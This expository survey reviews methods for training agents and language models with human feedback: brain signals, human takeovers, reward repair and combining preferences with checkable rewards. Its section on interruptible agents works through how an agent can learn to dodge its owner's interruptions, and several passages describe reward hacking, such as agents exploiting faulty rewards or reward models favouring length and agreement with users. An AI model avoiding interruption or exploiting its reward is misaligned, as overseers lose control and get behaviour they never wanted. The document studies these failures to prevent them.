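Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, report a gain on a harder task, in which a simulated robot arm with seven joints had to move an object past obstacles. The task reward covered only success and collisions. For extra guidance, the researchers used error-related potentials, electrical responses that appear in the brain when a person notices a mistake. A neural network estimated from recordings of these responses the probability p that a person would see the robot's latest action as an error. The total reward was

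task reward + α × (0.5 − p)

If α is 0.3, the action earns an extra 0.12 when p is 0.1 and loses 0.12 when p is 0.9. When p is 0.5, the estimate is uncertain and there is no adjustment.

| Weight of the brain signal, α | Success rate | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (task reward only) | 22% | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 33% | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 37% | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 26% | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 1.86 |

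At a weight of 0.3, the agents also learned faster with signals from nearly all of the 12 people in the data. At 0.5, they succeeded less often than without any brain signal, but had the fewest collisions. Kim and colleagues attribute this to noise in the signal, which made the agents too cautious. The form of the reward may have contributed too, because an agent that avoids looking wrong can collect a small bonus at every step without finishing the task.

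The size of the gain is uncertain. The standard deviations of the success rates were around 40 percentage points, much larger than the differences between the rates, and the best weight was chosen from the same experiments used to measure the gain. The brain recordings came from an existing dataset in which people watched a different robot, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers matched them to the simulated arm's actions. The study therefore gives some support for adding a weak, frequent signal to a sparse reward, but it doesn't show that a person's brain could guide the arm in real time. It also didn't compare adding the signal to the reward with using it to bias the agent's choice of action.

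### Taking over the controls

A person can influence the choice of action most directly by intervening. In Human Intervention RL, which William Saunders and colleagues introduced in 2018, a person watches the agent train and blocks catastrophic actions. A program then learns from these examples to block similar actions. Zhang and colleagues compare this to combining TAMER with task reward, but without positive feedback.

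*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, which trains real robots with corrections of this kind. An operator first records a few dozen demonstrations and collects images of success and failure. A classifier trained on the images learns to recognise success and supplies the task reward. The robot practises while the operator watches and takes over with a hand controller when the robot needs help. The program saves the operator's corrections in two stores, one holding the demonstrations and the other holding the robot's own experience. Each update draws equally from both stores, so the corrections have extra influence.

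The tasks included inserting a memory module into a computer, assembling a car dashboard, fitting a timing belt and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. With 1 to 2.5 hours of training for most tasks, the robots reached near-perfect success rates. On average, they succeeded twice as often as robots trained to imitate people and finished 1.8 times as fast. The main imitation method also used human corrections, so the improvement suggests learning from the task reward mattered as well.

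Luo and colleagues then tested the system without corrections. With neither demonstrations nor corrections, the robot never succeeded. With about 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it did considerably worse than the full system and failed completely at the dashboard task. This is probably because corrections show the robot how to recover from its own mistakes, while demonstrations mostly show good runs.

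*A VLA That Learns From Experience* (2025) describes RECAP, a method from the robotics company Physical Intelligence that applies corrections to a large model that controls a robot from images and written instructions. People mark each attempt as a success or failure, and the reward penalizes every step and heavily penalizes failure. A second model learns to predict how the attempt will go from any point. The program uses these predictions to estimate each action's advantage and label the action as good or not, but it labels all human corrections as good. The robot's policy then trains on all the data with these labels as an extra input. In use, the policy receives the "good" label so that it produces better actions.

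Physical Intelligence tested RECAP on folding laundry, assembling cardboard boxes and making espresso. On the hardest tasks, it more than doubled the number of successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates exceeded 90% on every task except folding the most varied laundry. For box assembly, each round of training used about 600 attempts without help and 360 with corrections. A policy that is already competent can sometimes improve without corrections. In a test that required the collar of a folded T-shirt to face up, two rounds of practice with reward alone raised the robot's success rate to 97%. Because the tasks differed, this result doesn't show how much the corrections contributed to box assembly.

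### Why some agents learn to avoid interruptions

Interventions can also change what an agent learns about the rest of its task. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a robot that can either sort boxes indoors or carry boxes in from outside. When it rains, its owner stops it and brings it indoors. The robot then earns less from working outside, so it may learn to stay indoors even in good weather, although the owner only wanted to protect it from the rain.

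Whether this happens depends on the learning rule. Suppose square 2 of the corridor also has a side exit that ends the attempt with a reward of 0.75. When the agent reaches square 3, its owner makes it step back to square 2 half the time. Without interruptions, stepping right from square 2 is worth 0.81, so the agent should ignore the exit.

Q-learning still reaches this conclusion. When it updates the value of stepping right from square 2, it uses the highest action value on square 3, which is 0.9 for continuing right, even if the owner has just made the agent step left. The result is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the agent keeps heading for square 5.

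SARSA uses the value of the action that actually follows. Half the time that action is a step right, worth 0.9, and half the time it is a step left to square 2, worth 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 if the agent then takes the exit. The average is about 0.79, so stepping right from square 2 is worth only 0.71. The side exit is worth 0.75, so the agent learns to leave by it before its owner can interrupt it.

Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning can still find the policy that would be best without interruptions if the agent keeps trying every action in every situation often enough. They also showed that SARSA can do this if its update rule uses the action the agent would have chosen itself instead of the one the owner imposed. In Knox and Stone's control-sharing tests, ordinary SARSA(λ) learned the values of a mixture of its own choices and TAMER's, but TAMER's share shrank over time.

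These guarantees hold only if the program records an interruption as a change of action. Suppose it instead records that the agent chose to step right from square 3 and ended up on square 2. Q-learning then treats the owner as part of the environment and lowers the value of stepping right from square 3 to 0.79. Stepping right from square 2 is again worth 0.71, and the agent takes the exit.

Designers of systems like HIL-SERL want the robot to learn from interventions, because the operator is demonstrating a better action. Like Q-learning, HIL-SERL's learning rule doesn't assume the operator will choose the robot's next action. But HIL-SERL uses neural networks and limited data, so Q-learning's theoretical guarantee doesn't apply. Luo and colleagues warn operators against repeatedly taking over for long stretches and finishing the task, especially early in training. The program may then overestimate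 the value of situations where the operator took over, even though the robot can't yet succeed from them on its own.

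## Can human feedback correct a reward that was written wrongly?

A wrongly written reward still contains information about what its author wanted. The sensor on square 5 of the corridor does not detect the parcel, but it leads the agent to the right square. Action biasing and PIES use the task reward to define the agent's goal, whereas the methods below use people's judgements for that and the written reward only as a hint.

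### The written reward as evidence

In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed inverse reward design, in which the agent treats its reward as evidence of what the designer wants. The agent assumes the designer chose this reward because it led to good behaviour in the situations the designer had in mind, and infers which goals would have made that choice sensible.

Suppose the owner wrote the reward for square 5 when the agent always started with the parcel on board. The agent considers three goals equally likely: the owner wants it to arrive, with or without the parcel; to deliver the parcel; or to stay away from square 5. The only other reward the owner considered would have kept the agent on square 1, which is worth 0 under all three goals. Assume the owner's chance of choosing a reward is proportional to e^(5V), where V is the return, under the owner's real goal, from the behaviour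 the reward produces.

| Possible goal | V of going to square 5 | Chance that the owner writes this reward | Probability of the goal afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrive | 0.729 | 97% | 49% |
| Deliver the parcel | 0.729 | 97% | 49% |
| Stay away | −0.729 | 3% | 1% |

Now the parcel lies on the floor of square 1, and picking it up takes a step. Leaving without the parcel is worth 0.35 on average over the three goals, and picking it up first is worth 0.64. The agent therefore picks up the parcel, although the written reward is higher for leaving it behind.

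This works because the written reward was good enough in the original corridor. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, by Stephane Hatgis-Kessell, Logan Mondal Bhamidipaty and Emma Brunskill, points out that inverse reward design depends on this assumption. If the parcel had been on the floor from the start and the owner had forgotten it, the agent would have taken the oversight as evidence for "arrive", raising its probability to 65% and leaving that of "deliver the parcel" at 33%. The owner could show which goal is right far more directly by watching one run with the parcel and one without, and saying which is better.

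### Learning the whole reward from comparisons

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues trained an agent from such comparisons, without a written reward. Their program shows a person pairs of short recordings of the agent's behaviour and fits a reward model to the person's choices, scoring each recording by the sum of the rewards predicted for its steps. Meanwhile, the agent learns from the reward model, and its new behaviour provides more recordings to compare. To save the person's time, the program trains several reward models and shows the pairs for which their predictions differ most.

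Learning a reward from scratch requires comparisons to convey even what a designer could have written down in a minute, and the goal can still be ambiguous after a great many answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained an agent this way on a small grid where a robot should water every tomato plant. The true reward counts only the first visit to each plant. Runs with more visits to tomato squares always won the comparisons, so after 1,800 of them the program had learned to reward any entry into a tomato square. The agent settled on one square and stayed there.

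### Adding a correction to the written reward

A natural compromise is to keep the written reward and learn only what is wrong with it. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, write the reward as a sum:

total reward = r⁰(s, a) + r′(s, a, r⁰)

Here r⁰ is the reward available before training and r′ is a neural network's correction. The program fits r′ to comparisons with the same penalty as an ordinary reward model, except that the total reward goes into the Bradley–Terry formula. In theory, a further penalty on the square of r′ keeps the correction small. In practice, the researchers limit r′ to values between −1 and 1 and rescale r⁰ to a similar size. With this limit, if r⁰ favours a bad step over a good one by more than 2, no correction can reverse their order.

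The researchers tried three sources for r⁰: a simple handwritten formula, such as the distance from the robot's hand to an object; reward code written by the language model GPT-5; and a reward inferred from demonstrations. They tested them on six simulated tasks with a robot arm, two of which gave the agent only camera images, and on two walking tasks. In the standard arm tasks, training used 50 comparisons every 5,000 steps, or 5,000 over a full run. All three versions learned faster than PEBBLE, a widely used method that learns the whole reward from comparisons. With a tenth as many comparisons, PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60%, while the versions with handwritten and GPT-5 rewards stayed at 85% or higher. In the two tasks where the researchers trained an agent on r⁰ alone, its success rate never exceeded 60%, so the correction accounted for much of the success.

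The written reward also reduced the harm from wrong answers. In a button-pressing task with 10% of comparisons reversed, an agent that learned the whole reward from comparisons succeeded 16% of the time, while one with a handwritten r⁰ succeeded 99%. With 15% reversed, success rates fell to 2% and 46%, respectively.

Cao and colleagues also moved policies trained in simulation to a real robot arm. On the hardest task, picking up a block and bringing it to a target, the policy with a correction succeeded in 85% of trials after 600,000 training steps and 95% after 800,000, while PEBBLE's policy failed every time. On an easier pushing task, PEBBLE's policy came close by the end, succeeding in 90% of trials compared with 95% for the policy with a correction.

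### When the written reward leads the agent astray

In most of these tasks, the written reward was incomplete but favoured roughly the right behaviour. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose tasks in which an agent that maximises the written reward behaves badly.

| Task | Fault in the written reward | What the agent does | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting lockdown rules in a simulated pandemic | Omits the political cost of lockdowns | Keeps strict rules when few people are infected | 6,241 |
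| Giving insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes | Puts the cost of treatment first | Saves money at the expense of the patient's health | 1,521 |
| Steering self-driving cars onto a motorway | Measures average speed instead of journey time | Blocks the slip road so that traffic on the motorway moves fast | 361 |
| Watering tomatoes on a grid | Counts all tomatoes as watered when the robot is at a sprinkler | Stays at the sprinkler | 361 |

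The residual method did poorly on the tomato grid. The written reward drew the agent to the sprinkler, so every run the program could offer for comparison ended there. Runs that passed more tomatoes on the way won the comparisons, so the program raised the reward for the tomatoes beside that route. The agent then went the same way again and never visited the plants at the other end of the grid. People in such a scheme can judge every comparison correctly and still not reveal the mistake, because no comparison includes a run that avoids it.

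The researchers' own method, preference-based reward repair (PBRR), adds runs from a second policy, the reference policy. This policy can be mediocre, such as one that imitates a few human drivers. In each round, the program trains an agent on the current reward, records the same number of runs from the agent and the reference policy, and collects a comparison of each agent run with each reference run. On the tomato grid, 19 runs of each kind give 361 comparisons.

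PBRR also changes how the program learns the correction. Write g for the correction to the reward of a single step, and g(A) for the discounted sum of corrections along run A. Training minimises

comparison penalty for (written reward + g)
+ λ₁ × average of [g(A)² + g(B)²] over pairs that the written reward ranks as people do
+ λ₂ × average of g(preferred run)² over the other pairs

The second line discourages changes where the written reward already agrees with people's preferences. The third applies to pairs where it disagrees. In the corridor, the written reward gives the run with the parcel a return of 0.656 and the run without it 0.729, but people prefer the run with the parcel. If nine people in ten do, the Bradley–Terry formula requires that run to score ln 9, or about 2.20, more than the other. The correction must also close the existing gap of 0.073, so it has to change the difference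 by about 2.27. It could raise the score of the run with the parcel or lower the score of the run without it, and the comparisons alone don't determine which. The third line penalizes raising the preferred run's score, so the program mostly lowers the other run's score.

This preference for lowering rewards is useful when people exploit a reward that is too high for something. It also matters because the preferred run may come from the mediocre reference policy. When the researchers removed the last two lines, the repaired reward was too high for that policy's poor actions. Both weights shrink as the number of correctly ranked pairs grows, so many comparisons can still outweigh the assumption.

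After two rounds, PBRR performed much better than learning the whole reward from comparisons on three of the four tasks: tomatoes (after 722 comparisons), insulin (3,042) and pandemic (12,482). The two methods performed equally well on the motorway task. By the end of training, PBRR had matched or beaten every alternative on every task, and it was steadier on all but the insulin task. Agents that learned the whole reward from comparisons sometimes got worse after receiving more comparisons, because a small change in the learned reward led to very different behaviour. The averages come from only three training runs per method, although PBRR's lead over each alternative was statistically significant at some point on every task except the motorway.

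The repaired rewards could still be exploited. When the researchers kept training against the final reward, the insulin agent eventually deteriorated, though the motorway and pandemic agents held their level or improved. The theory guarantees only that an agent whose policy has stopped changing is at least as good as the reference policy, provided the comparisons contain no errors, follow a particular model of human judgement and cover every pair of possible runs. In the experiments, PBRR did better than this, and it worked even with a randomly initialised reference policy, for which the guarantee means little.

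Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the residual method succeeded on robot arms and failed here because the handwritten rewards for the arms led to real progress. That can't be the whole explanation, because Cao and colleagues also reversed the sign of a handwritten reward, so that it paid the arm for moving away from its target, and the arm still learned to press the button every time. The correction network receives the value of r⁰ as an input and learned that lower was better. A reward that is wrong everywhere may be easier to repair than one that is right except in one attractive spot. With the reversed reward, almost any two recordings differ in how far the arm has strayed, so almost any comparison reveals the fault. The recordings near the sprinkler all have the same fault, so comparing them doesn't reveal it.

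### Several kinds of feedback about one reward

Comparisons are only one source of evidence about what people want. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, infer a single reward from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops, where a stop means that a person halts the agent in the middle of a run. For each kind, they write down how likely a piece of feedback would be if a given reward R were the true one. Bayes' rule then combines them:

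probability of R given all feedback ∝ prior probability of R × P(comparisons | R) × P(demonstrations | R) × P(ratings | R) × P(stops | R)

Comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Demonstrators favour actions with high values but don't always choose the best one. A rating from 1 to 5 depends, with some noise, on which of five bands the run's return falls into. The probability that the person stops the agent at a given moment is 1 − e^(−λD), where D measures how far the agent's recent actions have fallen short of the best available ones and λ measures how impatient the person is.

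In the corridor, suppose the agent sets off without the parcel and the owner stops it after one step. If the goal is to deliver the parcel, the agent would now have to go back for it, which lowers its best possible return from 0.656 to 0.531. With λ at 10, the owner would stop it 71% of the time. If the goal is only to arrive, the step was the best one available, and the formula gives a stop zero probability. A single stop therefore rules out "arrive" completely. This lets the agent learn quickly from a deliberate stop, but an accidental one would rule out "arrive" even if it were the true goal.

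Calculating these probabilities exactly is impossible for a realistic task, so MAVRL trains a neural network to estimate the reward for each step and the uncertainty of that estimate. A second network estimates action values, which the formulas for demonstrations and stops require. Nobody has to set by hand how much a rating counts against a comparison, but this still depends on the assumptions people make about noise. In one test on three small grids, agents using all four kinds of feedback scored between 95 and 100. When the researchers replaced the demonstrations with almost random behaviour but left the program treating them as expert demonstrations, the scores fell to 38, 50 and 73, even though the other three kinds of feedback were as good as before.

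The benefit of combining different kinds of feedback is easy to overrate, because adding a kind usually also increases the total amount of feedback. On a grid with a cliff, an agent trained on all four kinds scored 91, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is an agent trained on the true reward. The best agent trained on a single kind, demonstrations, scored 63. But that agent learned from one demonstration, while the agent trained on all four kinds had 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, 256 stops and a demonstration.

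Baur and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which every agent received the same total amount of feedback, 64 pieces in most tasks and 256 in a simulated moon landing. An automatic search chose how to divide the total among the kinds of feedback.

| Task | Best single kind | Demonstrations and ratings | All four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 61.6 (ratings) | 99.1 | 61.9 |
| Grid with rare rewards | 70.0 (comparisons) | 88.2 | 52.9 |
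| Grid with traps | 74.5 (comparisons) | 55.5 | 46.3 |
| Moon landing | 115.7 (demonstrations) | 101.4 | 112.4 |

The methods barely differed on two further tasks, where nearly every combination scored close to 100. When the total amount of feedback was equal, using all four kinds never clearly beat the best single kind, and it did much worse on the grid with traps. Most of the advantage in the first test could therefore have come from the quantity of feedback. On the cliff grid, however, mixing two kinds helped without adding more feedback. Demonstrations alone scored 45 and ratings alone 62, but the same number of pieces divided between them scored 99. The two kinds complemented each other because a demonstration shows one good route but leaves the rest of the grid unknown, while ratings cover many places roughly.

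The low score of 52.9 may be partly chance, because the standard errors on the first two grids were mostly around 10 points. Four kinds of feedback should also have done about as well as the best single kind, since the search could have given that kind nearly all 64 pieces. They sometimes did worse, which suggests the search had trouble finding a good division. Equal numbers of pieces also do not mean equal information. A five-level rating can carry more than twice as much information as a comparison, and a demonstration records an expert's choice at every step of a run, though it takes a person more effort to give.

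### How much a second signal can save

In the simplest learning problem, the multi-armed bandit, researchers can say exactly when two signals are better than one. The learner repeatedly chooses among K options, with no states and no delayed consequences. In *Fusing Reward and Dueling Feedback in Stochastic Bandits*, by Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), the learner gets two kinds of feedback in each of T rounds. It tries one option and receives a numerical reward, and it has two options compared and learns which one won.

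Each inferior option k has two gaps. The reward gap Δᴿ is the best option's average reward minus k's. The comparison gap Δᴰ is the probability that the best option beats k, minus one half. Regret is the learner's total loss from not always choosing the best option, with losses in reward weighted by α and losses in comparisons by 1 − α.

To recognise that an option with gap Δ is inferior, a learner needs a number of trials proportional to log T / Δ². Each trial loses Δ, so the total loss is proportional to log T / Δ. Small gaps are therefore the expensive ones. Information from the two signals adds up, so the learner could mix them, but for each option it does best to rely on whichever is cheaper. Wang and colleagues prove that, under a condition usually met in practice, no consistently good method can have a regret that grows more slowly than a constant times

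log T × Σ min(α / Δᴿ, (1 − α) / Δᴰ)

where the sum runs over the inferior options. Take two inferior options, B and C, and let α be 0.5.

| Option | Δᴿ | Δᴰ | Cost through rewards, 0.5 / Δᴿ | Cost through comparisons, 0.5 / Δᴰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.1 | 0.25 | 5 | 2 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.05 | 1.25 | 10 |

A second signal helps to the extent that it clearly distinguishes options that the first distinguishes poorly. A learner that rejects both options through rewards has regret of 6.25 × log T, and one that uses only comparisons has regret of 12 × log T. With both signals, it can reject B through comparisons and C through rewards, which lowers regret to 3.25 × log T. If B's comparison gap were 0.05 as well, rejecting each option through comparisons would add 10 × log T. Rewards would add less regret for both options, so the lowest achievable regret would return to 6.25 × log T and comparisons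 would provide no benefit in the long run.

The learner doesn't know the gaps in advance, so it can't simply look up the cheaper signal. The researchers offer two ways round this. In elimination fusion, one procedure learns from rewards and another from comparisons, but they share a single list of candidates. As soon as either shows that an option is inferior, both drop it. The regret is at most proportional to

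log T × Σ (αΔᴿ + (1 − α)Δᴰ) / max((Δᴿ)², (Δᴰ)² / K)

The division by K means that comparisons become less useful as the number of options grows, because this procedure compares every remaining pair equally often.

Decomposition fusion separates exploration from exploitation. In each round it explores one doubtful option with one signal, chosen at random, and uses the other signal to play the option that currently looks best, which adds little regret. It explores through comparisons with probability α² / (α² + (1 − α)²), so it does so more often when losses in reward have more weight. Its regret matches the lower bound up to a constant factor. In one simulation, its regret was about 41 times lower than that of elimination fusion, whose regret was 81% lower than that of the same two procedures with separate lists. When α is 0 or 1, losses from one signal have no weight, so decomposition fusion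 does all its exploring with that signal and its regret stops growing with T.

This theory is about saving effort and doesn't address how to repair a goal, since Wang and colleagues assume that the option with the highest average reward also wins most of its comparisons. That assumption fails when the reward is written wrongly. Elimination fusion would then be dangerous, because the rewards could rule out the option people prefer before the comparisons could reveal that preference.

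### The objection that the people are simulated

Almost all the teachers in these experiments were programs that had access to the true reward. For PBRR, the program drew each answer from the Bradley–Terry formula, which the learner also used to interpret the answer. MAVRL's simulated teachers also behaved as its equations assume, except where the researchers deliberately altered them. Such tests show that a method can recover a hidden reward from answers of the expected form, but not whether people's answers have that form or whether a true reward exists at all in matters of taste.

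Researchers have a good reason for the practice. To measure whether a repaired reward is right, they need to know the right one, and they need thousands of answers. At one minute each, a single round of 6,241 comparisons for the pandemic task would take 104 hours, and each answer would require judging two whole lockdown strategies. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that expert answers on this scale would be prohibitively expensive. The expense justifies the practice in experiments, but it also makes their method harder to use as it stands.

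Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used whole runs rather than short recordings to make the simulated answers more realistic. Suppose a person sees two short recordings from the corridor. In one the agent walks from square 1 to square 3, and in the other from square 4 to square 2. Neither contains any reward, so a program that adds up rewards would score them equally, but most people would prefer the agent that is getting closer to its goal. In 2022, W. Bradley Knox and colleagues found that people's choices between short recordings depend more on how far the actions fall short of the best ones than on the rewards the recordings contain. Simulated answers based on summed rewards are therefore unrealistic for short recordings. Using whole runs, however, makes it harder for the learner to tell which step decided the answer.

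Only Cao and colleagues used feedback from real people. Five volunteers made 400 comparisons while a simulated robot arm learned to open a window, and the agent with a handwritten reward learned faster and succeeded more often than PEBBLE. The screen showed each recording's total reward above it, which the researchers call a soft reference. A volunteer who was unsure could have chosen the recording with the higher total, so even this test doesn't establish how well the method works with human judgement alone.

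The objection casts more doubt on the numbers of comparisons than on the explanations for failure. Real people's errors are likely to be less random than a 10% rate of reversed labels, and people also judge an agent partly by its past behavior. Both could raise the number of comparisons a method needs. But the agent that circled back to the sprinkler failed even though its simulated judges knew the true reward, and real people would not have been shown a better run either.

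## How are human preferences and checkable rewards combined in training language models?

Developers usually train a general-purpose language model on both human preferences and checkable rewards, because a program can check answers to only some of the requests people make. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) notes that recent open-weight models are trained on both, and attributes this to the signals' complementary strengths.

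### What each signal misses

A reward model trained on people's comparisons of answers can score an answer to any request, but Wang and colleagues say its weakness is low precision. It may give high scores for traits few people would defend as signs of quality, such as length or agreement with the user's beliefs.

An automatic check has low recall, meaning it rejects some correct answers. If the reference answer is "3 hours", a crude check marks "180 minutes" wrong. Better software reduces the problem. For example, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, used a program that accepts 2/4 and 0.5 as the same number. They still had to leave out proofs, which a program can't judge by matching a final answer, and multiple-choice questions, which a model can get right without useful reasoning.

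The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes training on checkable rewards as RLHF with a verification function in place of the reward model, and calls this an improvement because it needs no human feedback. That is reasonable for arithmetic, but no verification function can check whether a letter of condolence is tactful.

### The penalty for drifting

With either signal, developers usually penalise the model for moving away from a reference model, normally a copy of itself from the start of training. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *OMNI-THINKER*, calculate the penalty for each token, which is a word or part of a word:

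penalty = β × (r − ln r − 1)

Here r is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the trained model's. If the two probabilities are equal, r is 1 and the penalty is zero. If training has raised a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.4, r is 0.5 and the penalty is 0.19β. The part in brackets, averaged over tokens sampled from the trained model, equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

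The weight β determines how far a reward can move the model. In theory, the best trade-off multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If two equally likely answers have rewards of 1 and 0, the better-rewarded answer's probability rises to 88% with β at 0.5 and above 99.99% with β at 0.1. This does no harm if the reward is right, but if the reward is mistaken, the model would almost never give the better answer. Li and colleagues' formula allows a different β for each task, so a designer can hold the model closer to its starting point on tasks where the reward is less trustworthy.

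Keeping the reference model fixed can be riskier than updating it. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained on mathematics with a fixed reference model, answer length was more likely to collapse, and accuracy fell with it.

### One prompt in three arrangements

Suppose the prompt is "A train leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 12:10. How long does the journey take? Explain it to a ten-year-old." The model writes four answers. A program checks each answer for "2 hours 30 minutes", and a reward model scores each answer as a whole.

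A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. In the algorithm's simplest form, the difference is the answer's advantage, so training makes above-average answers more likely and below-average answers less likely.

| Answer | Check | Reward model | Advantage, check only | Advantage, reward model only | Advantage, sum of both |
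|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and clear | 1 | 2.0 | +0.50 | +1.25 | +1.75 |
| Right but curt | 1 | 0.2 | +0.50 | −0.55 | −0.05 |
| Wrong but clear | 0 | 1.8 | −0.50 | +1.05 | +0.55 |
| Wrong and muddled | 0 | −1.0 | −0.50 | −1.75 | −2.25 |

Under routing, the program chooses a reward signal for each prompt. It uses the reward model for a request to write a poem. A request to explain a sum to a child has a known answer, so the program checks the answer and ignores the reward model. Training then favours all correct answers equally, and the model gets no extra reward for explaining the sum well.

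In staged training, the language model learns from one signal first and then the other. If the check comes first, the two right answers become more common, and the reward model then scores the clear one higher. But the reward model doesn't test the arithmetic, so it also rewards the clear, wrong answer whenever that comes up. If the reward model comes first, the check can later make the wrong answer less common, but it does nothing to preserve clarity.

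The designer can also apply both signals to the same answer. In this example, adding them gives the clear, wrong answer a higher score than the curt, right one. The check would have to count for more than 1.6 to reverse that order. The right weight depends on the scale of the reward model's scores, so designers have developed other formulas for combining the two signals.

### Training on one reward or on both

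Lanchantin and colleagues tested routing and staging on the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They took mathematics problems from a public collection and conversational requests from logs of people's exchanges with ChatGPT. They rewarded mathematics responses by checking the answers and conversational responses by using an existing reward model.

The training algorithm was an online form of direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers. For a conversational request, the program pairs the answers with the highest and lowest scores. For a mathematics problem, it picks one correct answer and one incorrect answer at random. Training then raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. DPO uses the Bradley–Terry formula, but each answer's score is

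β × ln(probability under the trained model / probability under the reference model)

so the algorithm needs no separate drift penalty. Pairing also makes the two rewards easy to mix, since only the order of the answers matters and not whether the reward runs from 0 to 1 or from −20 to 20. If all the answers to a problem are right, or all are wrong, there is no pair to learn from. About half the mathematics problems dropped out of each batch for this reason, so the mixed run used 100,000 of them and 50,000 conversational requests.

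| Training | MATH500 | AMC23 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 23.7 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Check only | 58.7 | 32.9 | 36.2 | 34.9 |
| Reward model only | 35.0 | 15.0 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Reward model, then check | 54.7 | 30.4 | 71.9 | 62.3 |
| Check, then reward model | 33.3 | 13.2 | 78.8 | 61.2 |
| Both in every batch | 57.3 | 31.7 | 65.6 | 57.1 |

MATH500 and AMC23 are mathematics tests. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard test conversational answers, with the language model GPT-4o as judge.

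Training on the reward model alone lowered the model's MATH500 score by 12 points. Mixing both signals in every batch kept nearly all the gain from the checkable reward and did slightly better in conversation than training on the reward model alone. Using the signals one after the other worked well only when the checkable reward came last. When the reward model came last, the model lost all its gains in mathematics and ended up below its starting point.

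Surprisingly, mathematics training improved conversation, raising the AlpacaEval score from 62.8 to 71.9. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that the conversational tests contain some mathematics and coding questions. The amount of training may also matter, since the run with the reward model alone used 1,000 requests for 1,500 steps, while the combined runs could last up to 15,000 steps. The experiment is therefore better evidence that training with the reward model alone harms mathematics than that combining the signals improves conversation.

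The reward model also favoured long answers, so the trained models learned to write more. To limit this effect, the researchers adjusted the reward for length when choosing which saved version of each model to test.

### Which signal should come last?

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used human preferences only at the end of training its reasoning model R1, and R1 did not get worse at mathematics. The company first trained a model called R1-Zero using only rules that checked its answers and their format (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*). R1-Zero reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and it was weak at tasks such as writing.

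R1's developers started again from the base model, fine-tuning it on thousands of examples of readable reasoning and then using reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards. Next they fine-tuned it on a mixture of reasoning and other material, and finished with reinforcement learning for reasoning, helpfulness and harmlessness. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), preference rewards were used only in this last stage.

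| Model | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 24.7 | 53.6 |
| R1 after the readable examples | 59.0 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| After rule-based rewards | 74.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| After more fine-tuning | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| Final R1 | 79.8 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

R1's last training stage added about 25 points on AlpacaEval and 17 on Arena-Hard, with small gains in mathematics. That stage mixed reasoning questions with general requests, whereas Lanchantin and colleagues switched entirely to conversation. This probably explains much of the difference in results, although R1 was also a far larger model, and Guo and colleagues did not separate the effect of the preference reward from that of the new training material.

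According to the survey, rule-based rewards come first because reasoning skills are fragile early on and these rewards are a safer way to establish them. Lanchantin and colleagues cite DeepSeek's work among the evidence that reward models based on human preferences can lead to reward hacking and poor results on checkable tasks. Introducing a preference-based reward model late gives the language model less time to exploit it.

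Li and colleagues also put the open-ended task last, but based the order on measurements. Their system, Omni-Thinker, trains a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on four kinds of task. The table gives average scores.

| Task | Source of reward | Before training | Trained on this task only | All tasks mixed | Tasks in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Tests run on the code | 29.6 | 36.1 | 32.1 | 35.4 |
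| Mathematics | Match with the known answer | 55.5 | 56.9 | 54.8 | 60.4 |
| General questions | Match with the known answer | 41.5 | 51.3 | 48.8 | 52.2 |
| Creative writing | Comparison by a language model | 74.2 | 78.3 | 83.0 | 84.2 |

The best sequence was coding, mathematics, general questions and then writing. Li and colleagues report a relative gain of 6.2% over mixed training, or about 3.4 points on the average of the four scores.

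To choose the order of tasks, they trained the starting model on each task separately and measured how its scores on the other tasks changed. They then assumed that training on a task always changes another task's score by the same proportion. For example, training on general questions lowered the writing score from 74.2 to 63.0, a fall of 15%, while training on writing raised the score for general questions by about 1%. If writing comes first, its score should rise to 78.3 and then fall to about 66.5 after training on general questions. Writing should therefore come after general questions, which should keep its score at 78.3 and raise the score for general questions from 51.3 to about 51.9.

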